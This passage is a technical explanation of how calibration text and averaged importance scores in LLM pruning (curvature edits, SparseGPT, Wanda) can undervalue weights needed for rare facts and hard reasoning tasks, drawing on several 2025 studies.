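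Suppose one direction has a curvature of 2,000 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 on every token. Their average curvatures are 0.2 and 1, so an average score ranks the first as less important. If each has a coefficient of 0.05, removing the first raises the loss by 2.5 nats on the tokens that need it, which divides the probability of the right token by about 12. Removing the second raises the loss by about 0.001 nats on every token. Averaging the loss over all tokens hides damage to rare facts in the same way, but here averaging affects the choice of which directions to remove.

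Any score averaged over general text, even one based on exact curvature, can therefore undervalue rarely used weights. Some facts will not appear in the calibration set at all. A typical set has 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens in total. If a fact comes up once in 100 million tokens, the chance that the set contains it is about 0.3%. Even with the 20 million tokens used for OLMo-2, the chance would be 18%.

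This may help explain why the three ways of removing "small" parts affect rare facts differently. After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 lost 78% of its accuracy on which person runs a given company, one of the rarest relations tested, but almost none on common ones such as a country's largest city. The rarity ranking came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so it is approximate. By contrast, removing weak patterns from GPT-J helped rare facts most, and in Wu and colleagues' pruning tests, models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Only the curvature edit chose which directions to remove by how little they were used on average.

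The calibration sample can also be unrepresentative of common tasks. Xiong and colleagues compared the inputs to the tenth layer of LLaMA-2-7B on web text and on tasks such as WinoGrande, and found large differences in individual inputs. The overall pattern was more stable, with an average similarity of 0.96 between tasks and calibration text across layers. They correct for the differences by assuming that all of a layer's inputs grow or shrink by the same factor, so the correction can't represent a task that uses different inputs. With this correction and a change to how they treat attention layers, their method reached 61.1% accuracy at 50% sparsity, compared with 60.4% for SparseGPT.

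Changing the calibration text has had larger effects. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, removed half the weights of a 7B reasoning model with SparseGPT, using different texts to choose them. With ordinary pre-training text, accuracy fell by 3.3 points on GSM8K, to 89.4%, but by more than 10 points on each of the harder tests. Calibrating on worked mathematics problems gave scores 7 to 8 points higher than calibrating on pre-training text on the three hardest mathematics tests.

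Another paper with the same short title, *Think Before You Prune* (2025), describes a similar problem in structured pruning. It argues that importance scores should be based on the model's behaviour while it writes out its reasoning.

Hard tasks may therefore look more fragile than they are, partly because of the calibration text. Easy arithmetic survived when SparseGPT used general text to choose which weights to prune, but this choice underestimated the importance of weights needed for competition mathematics. Calibration text can't explain the results of plain magnitude pruning, which doesn't use any, but it does affect the many studies that use Wanda or SparseGPT to show that hard tasks fail first.

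However, harder tasks do not always depend more on matching calibration text. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) compared calibration texts across 24 datasets. The choice of text strongly affected performance on judging whether a review is positive, which is usually among the easiest tasks, but hardly affected performance on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

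Calibrating on text from one hard task also does not protect performance on another. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the model calibrated on mathematics scored 24.4% on graduate-level science questions with four options, no better than guessing. Calibrating on the model's own solutions to the same mathematics problems raised the score to 35.1%, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed the working and left only the final explanations. The gain came mostly from text in which the model reasoned as it would when answering, even though the subject was still mathematics.
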